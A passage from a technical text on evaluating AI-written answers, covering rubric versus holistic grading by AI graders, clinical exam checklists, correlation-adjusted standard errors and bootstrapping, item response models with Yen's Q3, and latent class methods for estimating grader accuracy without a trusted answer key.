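Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used 250 answers from InfoBench, a test of how well models follow instructions. Three experts had given each answer an overall mark from 1 to 5 and had also answered yes-or-no questions about each requirement. Two models did the same. The table shows their agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau:

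| How the model graded | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall mark | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| All yes-or-no questions in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Each question in its own request | 0.464 | 0.445 |

Most of the drop came from putting all the questions in one request, which made the models answer "yes" too often. When each question had its own request, the item scores came close to the overall marks.

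Even the remaining gap doesn't show that overall marks are more accurate, because Huynh and colleagues compared overall marks with the experts' overall marks, and item scores with the experts' item scores. The two sets of expert scores agreed at only 0.534, so they don't measure quite the same thing. The item score also counts every requirement equally, while an expert giving an overall mark can treat one failure as decisive.

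Results for school essays were mixed. In one set, GPT-4o agreed with people better on four of five criteria, such as organisation and word choice, than on the overall mark. In two other sets, it agreed less well on every criterion than on the overall mark. These comparisons show whether a model can judge a single quality of an essay, but not whether adding up such judgements gives a better total.

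*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) tested several grading methods on student essays, biology answers, logs of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. It recommends giving the grading model the whole rubric and asking for one score. Splitting the rubric into weighted criteria consistently did worse. Checking listed items one by one had no overall advantage, although it may help small models or suit tasks with long lists.

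The headline figure from RAND, a reduction in average error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the single-score method with baseline graders that Dev and colleagues also gave a single rubric. The baselines were different and mostly smaller models, so the figure reflects the choice of model and can't measure how much worse separate criteria are. A language model also generated the criteria in the failed method, and their weights were tuned on synthetic answers. That method's failure is a good reason to distrust automatic splitting of a rubric, but it is weaker evidence about items that experts write themselves.

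### Checklists and global ratings in clinical exams

Medical educators have studied the choice between itemized and overall grading for decades. In a clinical skills exam, candidates perform tasks at a series of stations, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. Examiners can tick off actions on a checklist or use a global rating scale to judge how well the candidate performed.

Ilgen and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales in simulation-based assessment*, found 45 studies that used both. They pooled the reliability figures:

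| What the reliability figure measures | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between examiners | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Consistency of candidates' scores across stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Examiners agreed with each other about equally well whether they used checklists or global ratings, and the two kinds of score had a correlation of 0.76. Candidates' checklist scores varied more from station to station, so an exam needs more stations to measure general skill with checklists. A confident manner that impresses examiners at every station could also partly explain why global ratings were more consistent. Global rating scales often consist of several broad ratings, such as how smoothly a surgeon handles instruments, so they are only roughly equivalent to a single grade for a whole answer.

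Reliability doesn't show whether checklists or global ratings better reflect expertise. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges and colleagues (1999) compared both kinds of score with years of training. Fourteen medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors interviewed actors playing patients. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings but the worst checklist scores.

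A likely explanation is that experienced doctors ask fewer questions because they know which ones matter, while a checklist rewards thoroughness. Physicians' written answers may have met only a third of the ClinConsensus items for a similar reason. But experience is an imperfect criterion too. The three groups didn't differ significantly in diagnostic accuracy, and an examiner may recognise an experienced doctor and rate them higher for that reason.

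### Choosing a method for the decision

Pairwise comparison is a good way to rank answers when the graders know the subject and the differences are hard to list in advance. The evaluator should ask for answers of similar length and show each pair in both orders, because Nagl reports that AI graders have position and length biases. If the answers differ mainly in which points they cover, a rubric can rank them just as well, as the law exams show.

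To find an answer's faults, an evaluator needs items or written reasons, because a preference for answer A over answer B doesn't show the writer of B what to fix. But items cover only the faults that someone thought to list, so a rubric should include at least one open item about omissions. Asgari and colleagues had a model revise its checks after seeing labelled examples, and the model added a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. The revised rubric caught all the omissions that its author hadn't anticipated. Since physicians often disagree about single items, an evaluator should also get a second verdict before concluding from one failed item that the answer has that fault.

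Pass-or-fail decisions need a fixed standard, which pairwise comparison doesn't provide. If two answers both make the dangerous recommendation of ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, one of them still wins. A high correlation with expert grades isn't enough either. Nagl points out that the correlation can be perfect even if every grade is three points too high, which leaves the ranking intact but lets weak candidates pass.

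The evaluator should therefore check separately how many good answers fail and how many bad ones pass. One of the model-written rubrics that Asgari and colleagues tested caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. It would be right 89% of the time on a test set where 90% of the reports are flawed, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, if half were flawed.

The safest choice for high-stakes decisions is to use items to check the requirements an answer must meet, and to have a qualified person read the whole answer before it passes. GPT-4o's marks in the Polish exam show why a model with a rubric shouldn't decide alone.

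Some medical schools combine the two kinds of judgement in a technique called borderline regression. Examiners fill in a checklist and separately rate each performance, for instance as 1 (fail), 2 (borderline), 3 (pass) or 4 (good). The school then fits a straight line that predicts the checklist score from the rating. If the line is

checklist score = 40 + 10 × rating

a borderline performance corresponds to a score of 60, and this becomes the pass mark. The whole-performance ratings determine how many points are enough, and the checklist shows each candidate where they lost them. A candidate can still reach 60 points after a dangerous mistake, so the exam may also need a gate.

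## Measuring how far items in one answer rise and fall together

An evaluator needs to know how precise a model's average score is before comparing it with a pass mark or another model's average. Claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so 1,000 verdicts on 100 answers with ten claims each carry less information than 1,000 verdicts on separate answers. Calculating the precision as if the 1,000 verdicts were independent would therefore overstate it.

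### Why items move together

A single misunderstanding can make several claims in an answer wrong, as with follow-on errors in exams. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), an expert asked a question-answering system about "BVI noise", the sound of blade vortex interaction. The system expanded "BVI" as "boundary value problem" and then discussed the wrong kind of sound source.

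Models may justify a mistake that they could recognise. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, collected wrong answers that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had justified with further false claims. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

Errors also cluster because a model knows little about some subjects. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a claim was 1.28 to 2.85 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported, and the ratio was higher in larger models. Among answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio was 1.08 to 1.71. So ignorance of a whole subject seems to explain only part of the clustering.

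It is hard to tell how often one error causes the next. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but substituting a different wrong fact lowered it about as much. The models could rarely supply the correct fact themselves, answering only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked again. The researchers had also selected answers with claims built on the error, so almost any change to the text might have lowered the error rate. When Zhao and colleagues planted an error in the first sentence of a biography, later sentences were about as accurate as before.

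Claims correlate whether one error leads to another or both errors come from the same gap in knowledge. The cause of the correlation doesn't matter for the precision of the score.

Items also correlate when one implies another. Suppose 80% of answers mention paracetamol and 50% give its dose limit. Every answer that gives the limit also mentions the drug, so 50% of answers meet both items, compared with 40% if the items were unrelated (0.8 × 0.5). The correlation is

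(0.50 − 0.40) / √(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5

Two items with overlapping wording can correlate even more strongly. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with its own rubrics, requires that each item's score not depend on other items. This rule helps prevent double counting, but it can't make the verdicts statistically independent, because a well-informed answer tends to meet many items however carefully the rubric's writer has separated them.

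Graders add some correlation when their judgement of one item affects their judgement of the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had language models grade Brazilian school essays on five skills. Some correlation between the five scores remained after a statistical model had accounted for the quality of the essay. When six of the cheaper models scored each skill in a separate request, the median of this leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses one request per item in its main tests to reduce the halo effect. People show this effect too, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models showed more of it than trained people did. Separate requests can reduce the correlation that comes from grading, but not the correlation in the answers themselves.

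### How much precision the correlation costs

Suppose an answer has m items. Each verdict has the variance σ², and every pair of verdicts has the correlation r. The variance of their sum contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ²:

variance of the sum = mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²

The answer's score is the sum divided by m, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by m²:

variance of the score = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

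With unrelated items, the variance would be σ²/m. The correlation therefore multiplies it by

inflation = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here r is the intraclass correlation of verdicts in the same answer. Survey statisticians call the inflation the design effect. The effective number of verdicts is the total number divided by the design effect.

If 80% of the claims in the 100 ten-claim answers are correct and r is 0.3, the inflation is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the effective number of claims is 1,000/3.7, or about 270. The standard error, which measures how much the average typically varies between samples, is √(0.8 × 0.2/270), or about 2.4 percentage points.

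| | Claims treated as independent | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 1,000 | 270 |
| Standard error | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 77.5% to 82.5% | 75.2% to 84.8% |

A rival model with a true score of 84% would look clearly better according to the first column but not according to the second.

An evaluator can estimate r by applying the formula for kappa to pairs of claims from the same answer instead of pairs of graders. If two such claims get different verdicts 22.4% of the time, compared with 32% for unrelated claims, then r = 1 − 22.4/32 = 0.3.

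Each additional claim from the same answer adds less information. With r = 0.3, ten claims give as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and no answer can give more than the equivalent of 1/0.3, or 3.3, however many claims it contains. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives the same limit, 1/r, for repeated ratings of a single item. Many short answers are therefore better than a few long ones when the total number of claims is fixed. For a total of 1,000 claims, 50 answers with 20 claims each are equivalent to 149 independent claims, while 500 answers with two claims each are equivalent to 769.

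Answers can also be correlated with each other. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. Answers to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, this correlation inflated the variance by a factor of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

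The loss is even greater in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice with about 45 questions based on each rule. Results on questions from the same rule had an average correlation of 0.90. This reduced the effective number of questions in the whole benchmark to about 130, too few to distinguish the three leading models.

### Resampling whole answers

The formula assumes that every answer has the same number of claims. It can also be inaccurate when the number of claims is related to the score, which is likely here because longer answers tend to be less precise. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example from another setting, where larger groups of data tended to have lower scores. The formula predicted that grouping would make an estimated cut-off vary 5.55 times as much as it would with independent data, while resampling gave an estimate of 4.46 times. The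 two methods nearly agreed on synthetic data where group size was unrelated to score.

Resampling, also called the bootstrap, needs neither assumption and no estimate of r:

1. From the 100 answers, draw 100 at random, allowing repeats. Keep every claim in each answer drawn.
2. Calculate the score in the usual way.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Use the standard deviation of the resulting scores as the standard error, and the range that contains the middle 95% of them as a confidence interval.

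Drawing claims individually would separate those from the same answer and produce the misleading 1.3 points again. *Reliability Scales Inversely* resamples whole responses when it calculates intervals for its ratios.

If the evaluator averages by answer, the standard error can be calculated without resampling. Each answer's score counts as one observation, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of answers. In the example, the scores have a standard deviation of 24 points, so the standard error is 24/√100 = 2.4 points. Resampling is more useful for complicated totals, such as a pooled share of claims from answers of different lengths.

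The evaluator should resample the largest group whose members are related. If a model answered every question five times, the evaluator should draw questions and keep all five answers to each. When comparing two models on the same questions, the evaluator should keep both models' answers to each question drawn. A hard question tends to lower both scores, and much of this shared variation cancels out in the difference between them.

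Resampling intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only a handful of answers. If the grader wrongly passes the ibuprofen claim every time, each new sample will contain the same mistake. Resampling also can't show whether to average by answer or by claim, and the choice can change the result. In the data from *The Exceedance Design Effect*, switching from equal weight per row to equal weight per question moved one result from 0.891 to 0.841.

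### Correlation that overall quality can explain

Items can correlate simply because some answers are better than others. Suppose half of the answers are good and meet each of two items 90% of the time, while the other half are poor and meet each 50% of the time. Within each half, the two items are unrelated.

Across all the answers, each item has a pass rate of 70%. An answer meets both items 53% of the time (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.5²), compared with 49% if the items were unrelated overall. The correlation between them is (0.53 − 0.49)/(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.19. But if you know whether an answer is good or poor, the result on one item doesn't help you predict the other.

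To calculate a standard error, an evaluator needs the overall correlation of 0.19, whatever causes it. But to tell whether two items duplicate each other, the evaluator has to check whether they still correlate among answers of equal quality. Whitening, which gives correlated items less weight, uses only the overall correlation.

Items that don't correlate at equal quality are conditionally independent. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, call this local independence.

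### The item response model and Yen's Q3

Real answers don't fall neatly into good and poor, so researchers place them on a continuous scale. Item response models, which come from educational testing, link an answer's quality to its chance of meeting each item. A common version is

P(item met) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(z − b)))

Here z is the quality of the answer and b is the difficulty of the item, on the same scale. When z equals b, the answer has a 50% chance of meeting the item. The discrimination, a, controls how quickly that chance rises with quality. If z is one unit above b, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2.

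Some items are easy to meet by luck or habit. A weak answer may include "see a doctor" because the model adds it to everything. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use a version with a third parameter, c, for the chance that even a very weak respondent succeeds:

P(item met) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(z − b)))

Under local independence, the probability of a pattern of verdicts is the product of the probabilities of each item's verdict. The fitting procedure searches for the difficulties, discriminations and qualities that best explain the observed patterns. It returns estimates even if the model is wrong, so researchers need to check the fit. Li and colleagues checked an earlier method that estimated up to 15 abilities from the results of 395 models, and it fitted badly on all five of their benchmarks.

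The psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced a test for the remaining correlation in 1984. Her statistic, Q3, takes three steps:

1. Fit the model and calculate each answer's chance of meeting each item.
2. Subtract this chance from the verdict, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The result is the residual.
3. For each pair of items, correlate the residuals across all the answers.

Suppose the model gives an answer a 70% chance of advising against ibuprofen and a 60% chance of telling the patient which painkillers to avoid. If the answer does both, the residuals are 0.3 and 0.4. If it does neither, they are −0.7 and −0.6. If most answers of similar quality do both or neither, Q3 is positive and the two items probably overlap. A negative Q3 means that answers tend to meet one item but not the other, as may happen when there is little room for both points.

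Q3 depends on how the researcher fits the model. Sunkavalli used a related statistic to measure halo in the scores two people gave to essays. It ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only human graders and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included machine graders, although the essays and the people's scores were the same. A single value of Q3 therefore means little without a benchmark from data where the items are known to be independent.

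### Strong correlations in consulting reports

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) measured overall correlation. Three AI research agents each attempted 70 consulting tasks, for a total of 210 attempts. A former consultant scored each attempt from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution precision and format.

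The correlations between criteria averaged 0.60, ranging from 0.45 (data integrity and format) to 0.74 (data integrity and execution precision). With five criteria, that average gives an inflation of 3.4 and an effective number of about 1.5, so the five scores together carry about as much information as one or two independent scores.

Asthana and colleagues suggest that the criteria measure two or three underlying qualities. The average correlation can't show this, because a single quality could also produce an average of 0.60. But the pattern of the correlations supports them. If one quality explained everything, each correlation would be the product of two numbers, one for each criterion's link to that quality. Any way of splitting four criteria into two pairs would then give the same product of correlations. Leaving out analytical rigour, the results are:

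| Pairs | Product of correlations |
|---|---|
| Data integrity with execution, relevance with format | 0.74 × 0.66 = 0.49 |
| Data integrity with relevance, execution with format | 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.29 |
| Data integrity with format, relevance with execution | 0.45 × 0.56 = 0.25 |

The first product is much larger, probably by more than chance would produce. The two criteria about getting things right rise and fall together more closely than they would if a single quality explained the scores, and so do the two about giving the client something usable.

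The same expert scored all five criteria for an attempt, so a halo effect may have raised the correlations. A second expert reviewed the scores but didn't grade the attempts independently, so we can't tell from the data how much the effect raised them, if at all.

### Weaker correlations within one question

Yazdani and colleagues tested how far items still rise and fall together after accounting for answer quality. For each question in four sets, they took 48 answers and had GPT-5.5 judge each rubric item in a separate request. They then fitted an item response model to each question.

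To calculate Q3 for two items, they estimated each answer's quality from the other items only, so that the two verdicts being tested didn't influence the estimate. They also simulated data from each fitted model, in which local independence held exactly, and ran the same analysis on it. They flagged a pair if its Q3 was further from zero than 95% of the simulated values.

The table shows the average correlation between items and the share of their dependence that quality explained. The last two columns give the share of pairs flagged for a positive Q3, with the share in the simulated data in brackets. The researchers measured similarity by the words two items share, giving less weight to common words.

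| Question set | Average correlation | Explained by quality | Least similar pairs flagged | Most similar pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.04 | 72.8% | 3.9% (4.2%) | 23.5% (11.6%) |
| Science | 0.09 | 76.4% | 4.2% (3.6%) | 20.2% (12.2%) |
| RaR Science | 0.12 | 75.4% | 3.1% (2.7%) | 13.7% (10.3%) |
| RubricBench | 0.11 | 85.3% | 3.4% (4.1%) | 16.4% (10.7%) |

Answer quality explained most of the dependence between items in every set. Only similarly worded items overlapped more often than the simulations predicted, so a rubric writer looking for duplicates should start with the pairs that share the most words.

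Yazdani and colleagues also found local independence failing in the other direction, with 6.0% to 11.2% of pairs flagged for a negative Q3. Counting both directions, they flagged 12.0% to 16.8% of pairs, when only 5% should have been flagged if the model were right. The negative values may have arisen because an answer that included one point had to leave out another, or because it took one of several alternative approaches that the rubric rewarded separately.

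"Quality" in such a model is whatever makes the items rise and fall together. It could partly reflect length, since longer answers tend to cover more items, or GPT-5.5 being more lenient towards certain answers. A high explained share therefore shows that one scale summarises the verdicts well, but that scale may not measure what a doctor or scientist would call quality.

### Why the two results are compatible

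A correlation of 0.60 measures how strongly items rise and fall together, while an explained share of 80% measures how much of that correlation quality explains. Quality can explain nearly all of a strong correlation or little of a weak one.

The overall correlations also differ, at 0.45 to 0.74 in the consulting study and 0.04 to 0.12 on average in the other. Several differences in design probably contribute:

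- Asthana and colleagues pooled 70 tasks and three agents. Hard tasks and weak agents lower all five scores together. Yazdani and colleagues compared only answers to the same question.
- The consulting criteria are broad, so one wrong number can lower the scores for data integrity, rigour and execution. A narrow yes-or-no item covers less, and a single verdict contains more random variation, which weakens correlations.
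- One expert scored all the consulting criteria, while GPT-5.5 saw one item at a time.

Differences between the agents may matter least. The consulting tasks also had yes-or-no checks, and the share of checks an attempt passed correlated with its average expert score at 0.80 overall and at 0.75 to 0.77 within each agent.

Even weak correlations matter when a rubric is long. With 20 items, averages of 0.04 and 0.12 give inflations of about 1.8 and 3.3.

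### What 48 answers can show

A correlation calculated from 48 answers has a standard error of about 0.14 (1/√48), so two unrelated items can easily show a correlation of 0.2 or more by chance. A threshold of 0.28, or two standard errors, will flag a pair with a true remaining correlation of 0.2 less than a third of the time. It would also flag nine or ten of the 190 pairs in a 20-item rubric even if the model were right. The method can show how common overlap is across many questions, but someone still has to read a flagged pair to decide whether its items duplicate each other.

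Larger samples can reveal persistent links between particular items. Hardy and colleagues analysed the results of more than 4,000 language models on six benchmarks. Some pairs of questions remained linked after they accounted for general ability and for a separate ability on each benchmark. Even this sample is effectively smaller than it looks, because many of the models are modified copies of a few originals.

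Answers from one model to one question also can't show how items vary across different models or questions. An item that all 48 answers meet doesn't vary, so its correlation with other items can't be calculated, and Yazdani and colleagues had to leave such items out. If a model recommends ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin once in 200 answers, a sample of 48 will usually not contain the mistake, so the evaluator can't learn which other errors tend to come with it.

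## Estimating accuracy when no answer key can be trusted

An evaluator who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct its pass rate, but measuring them normally requires items with trusted verdicts, which are often unavailable. Experts disagree even on yes-or-no items, so an evaluator who took one physician's verdicts as the truth would count some of the physician's mistakes as the grader's errors.

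Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reports that about a third of medical articles that evaluated a test had no well-defined gold standard. One solution is to apply several imperfect tests to the same patients and estimate each test's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) does this for human observers, such as anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

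Graders who reach their verdicts separately should agree mostly because they are right. So the more often a grader agrees with the others, the more accurate that grader probably is.

### Three accuracies from three agreement rates

Suppose graders A, B and C judge the same large set of claims. A and B agree on 74% of them, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Assume that each grader errs equally often on true and false claims, and that the graders' errors are independent.

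Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, then

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simple product:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

For graders with equal error rates, 2a − 1 is Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The three agreement rates therefore give three equations:

- J_A × J_B = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
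- J_A × J_C = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32
- J_B × J_C = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying J_A J_B by J_A J_C and dividing by J_B J_C gives J_A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so J_A is 0.8. Then J_B is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and J_C is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. Accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so graders A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell give the general formula in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*.

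Real graders rarely err equally often on true and false claims. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises the formula for merging the two error rates into one. Suppose that 80% of claims are true and that each of three graders correctly judges 95% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones. Each grader is right 86% of the time, but any two agree on 82.4% of claims, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 90%.

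Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid this by using covariances. For two graders, the covariance is the share of claims that both pass minus the product of their pass rates. For three, it is the average product of the verdicts' distances from each grader's pass rate. If π is the share of claims that are true, then

covariance of A and B = π(1 − π) × J_A × J_B

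covariance of A, B and C = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) × J_A × J_B × J_C

Here each pair has a covariance of 0.0324, and the three-way covariance is −0.00875. Squaring the three-way figure and dividing by the product of the three pairwise ones removes every J:

(1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)) = 0.00875² / 0.0324³ = 2.25

The solutions are π = 0.8 and π = 0.2. The three-way covariance is negative, so π must be 0.8 if the graders' J values are positive. Each J is then √(0.0324/0.16), or 0.45, and combining these values with the pass rates recovers the sensitivity of 0.95 and the specificity of 0.5.

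### The latent class likelihood

With more graders or some missing verdicts, statisticians usually fit a latent class model instead of solving equations by hand. For a claim judged by R graders, the probability of a particular pattern of verdicts is

P(pattern) = π × ∏ Seⱼ^vⱼ (1 − Seⱼ)^(1 − vⱼ) + (1 − π) × ∏ (1 − Spⱼ)^vⱼ Spⱼ^(1 − vⱼ)

- π is the share of all claims that are true.
- vⱼ is grader j's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
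- Seⱼ and Spⱼ are grader j's sensitivity and specificity.
- ∏ means that the terms for all R graders are multiplied together.

The part before the plus sign covers the case where the claim is true, and the part after it covers the case where it is false. Multiplying the graders' terms is correct only if their verdicts are independent once the truth is known. The likelihood is the product of P(pattern) over all the claims, and the fitting procedure searches for the values of π, Se and Sp that maximize it.

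The model also estimates whether each claim is true. Suppose that 80% of claims are true, and that A passes a claim while B and C fail it, with the accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% from before:

- If the claim is true: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0432
- If it is false: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.0112

The chance that the claim is true is 0.0432/(0.0432 + 0.0112), or 79%, even though the majority marked it false. This result depends on π. *SkillAggregation* (2024) describes a version of the method for AI judges that leaves π out, which is equivalent to assuming that half of the claims are true. Under that assumption, the chance that this claim is true drops to 49%.

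Dawid and Skene fitted the model with the EM algorithm, which they call slow but sure:

1. Start with a guess for each claim, such as the share of graders who passed it.
2. Treat the guesses as probabilities and calculate π and every grader's error rates. A grader's sensitivity, for example, is the sum of the probabilities for the claims that the grader passed, divided by the sum for all claims.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is true.
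4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, warn that this often produces implausible error rates of exactly 0 or 1. Their software starts with a weak assumption that graders are right 60% of the time, which has the weight of about eight imaginary verdicts for each true category.

Walter and Irwig fitted the model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three readers had looked for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The table compares the model's estimates with those from treating the majority verdict as the truth:

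| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases missed, latent class model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Cases missed, majority as truth | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| False alarms, latent class model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| False alarms, majority as truth | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |

Scoring the three readers against their majority verdict makes them all look better at finding cases, because each reader helps form the majority and a case that two readers miss counts as a healthy man. But the model's estimates of missed cases are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 5% of the men had the condition. An evaluator of mostly accurate answers will have the same difficulty estimating specificity, since few claims are false.

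### Why the method needs three graders

A model can't estimate more unknowns than the data provide numbers. R graders can produce 2^R patterns of yes and no. The shares of these patterns must add up to 1, so the data provide 2^R − 1 independent numbers. The unknowns are a sensitivity and a specificity for each grader, plus π:

| Graders | Unknowns | Numbers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
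| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Three graders provide just enough data to estimate the model, with none left to check whether it fits. Adding a fourth gives the evaluator six spare numbers for that check.

Three runs of the same grader are also enough, because there are only three unknowns and the shares of claims that pass zero, one, two or three times provide three independent numbers. The runs must still make independent errors, which is a much stronger assumption for one model than for three different graders.

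### Two graders and two populations

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates without a trusted answer key if researchers apply both to two populations with different disease rates. Each population provides three numbers, six in total. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates.

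A small example shows how the second population helps. Suppose graders A and B judge two groups of claims:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 76% | 55% |
| B passes | 70% | 55% |
| Both pass | 58.8% | 39% |
| Covariance | 0.056 | 0.0875 |

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, set out the relations that solve the problem. The difference between a grader's two pass rates is J × (π₁ − π₂), which is 0.21 for A and 0.15 for B. The covariance in each group is J_A × J_B × π(1 − π). Dividing each covariance by the product of the two differences removes both J values:

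π₁(1 − π₁) / (π₁ − π₂)² = 0.056 / (0.21 × 0.15) = 1.78

π₂(1 − π₂) / (π₁ − π₂)² = 0.0875 / (0.21 × 0.15) = 2.78

True rates of 80% and 50% satisfy both equations, so J_A is 0.21/0.3 = 0.7 and J_B is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. From the pass rates, A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and B has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7.

If the two groups had the same true rate, both differences would be zero and the division would be impossible. If the differences were small, sampling error would make the result unreliable. For example, if the true rates were 3 points apart, A's pass rates would differ by 2.1 points, which is about the standard error of that difference with 1,000 independent claims in each group.

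Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine. Their data covered 555 people from an American school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with laboratory-proven tuberculosis, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

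The agreement is encouraging, but these patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, so it isn't an independent check. Hui and Walter also suggest that assuming independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example used two tests of the same skin reaction.

### Why graders must be better than chance

The equation J_A² = 0.64 has a second solution, J_A = −0.8. With this solution, the three graders have accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, which produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%.

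The full model has the same symmetry. Swapping the true and false labels on every claim changes π to 1 − π, each sensitivity to 1 − specificity, and each specificity to 1 − sensitivity. The probability of every pattern stays the same, so the evaluator can't tell the two versions apart with any amount of data. The evaluator has to rule one out by assuming that the graders are better than chance, meaning that sensitivity and specificity sum to more than 1. Hui and Walter need this assumption for only one of their tests, because it fixes the labels for both.

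A grader can be better than chance and still be wrong about most false items. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, the smallest model accepted 78.6% of incorrect answers, but it was still better than chance because it accepted correct ones slightly more often, at about 88%. A grader that only guesses, however, adds no information. If grader C guessed in the three-grader example, J_C would be 0 and the only usable equation would be J_A × J_B = 0.48, which many pairs of accuracies satisfy.

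*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits Dawid and Skene's model to a panel of AI judges and picks the version that agrees better with the majority vote. This works if the majority is right on more than half of all the items.

All of these results also assume conditional independence. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that without either this assumption or outside information about error rates, the verdicts are compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%.

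### Two hidden states in a long answer

In tuberculosis testing, the hidden state is whether the patient has the disease. For a long answer, it can be either whether each claim is true, with graders as the tests, or whether the whole answer is correct, with rubric items as the tests.

| | Truth of each claim | Correctness of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Graders | Rubric items |
| What the model estimates | The share of claims that are true, and each grader's sensitivity and specificity | The share of answers that are correct, and how often correct and incorrect answers meet each item |
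| What must be independent | Different graders' errors on the same claim | Verdicts on different items, among correct answers and among incorrect ones |
| Minimum for one population | Three graders | Three items that apply to every answer |

When the hidden state is whether a claim is true, answers can have any number of claims. The estimated share of true claims then gives each claim equal weight. To give each answer equal weight instead, the evaluator can average the model's probabilities that the claims are true within each answer, and then average across answers. The standard errors should again come from resampling whole answers.

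When the hidden state is the correctness of the whole answer, the model finds weights for the items. Suppose half of all answers to the warfarin question are correct. Correct answers advise against ibuprofen 95% of the time and incorrect ones 10% of the time. Four other items are less telling, and 90% of correct and 60% of incorrect answers meet each of them. For an answer that meets those four but doesn't advise against ibuprofen, the odds of being correct are

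(0.9/0.6)⁴ × (0.05/0.90) = 5.06 × 0.056 = 0.28
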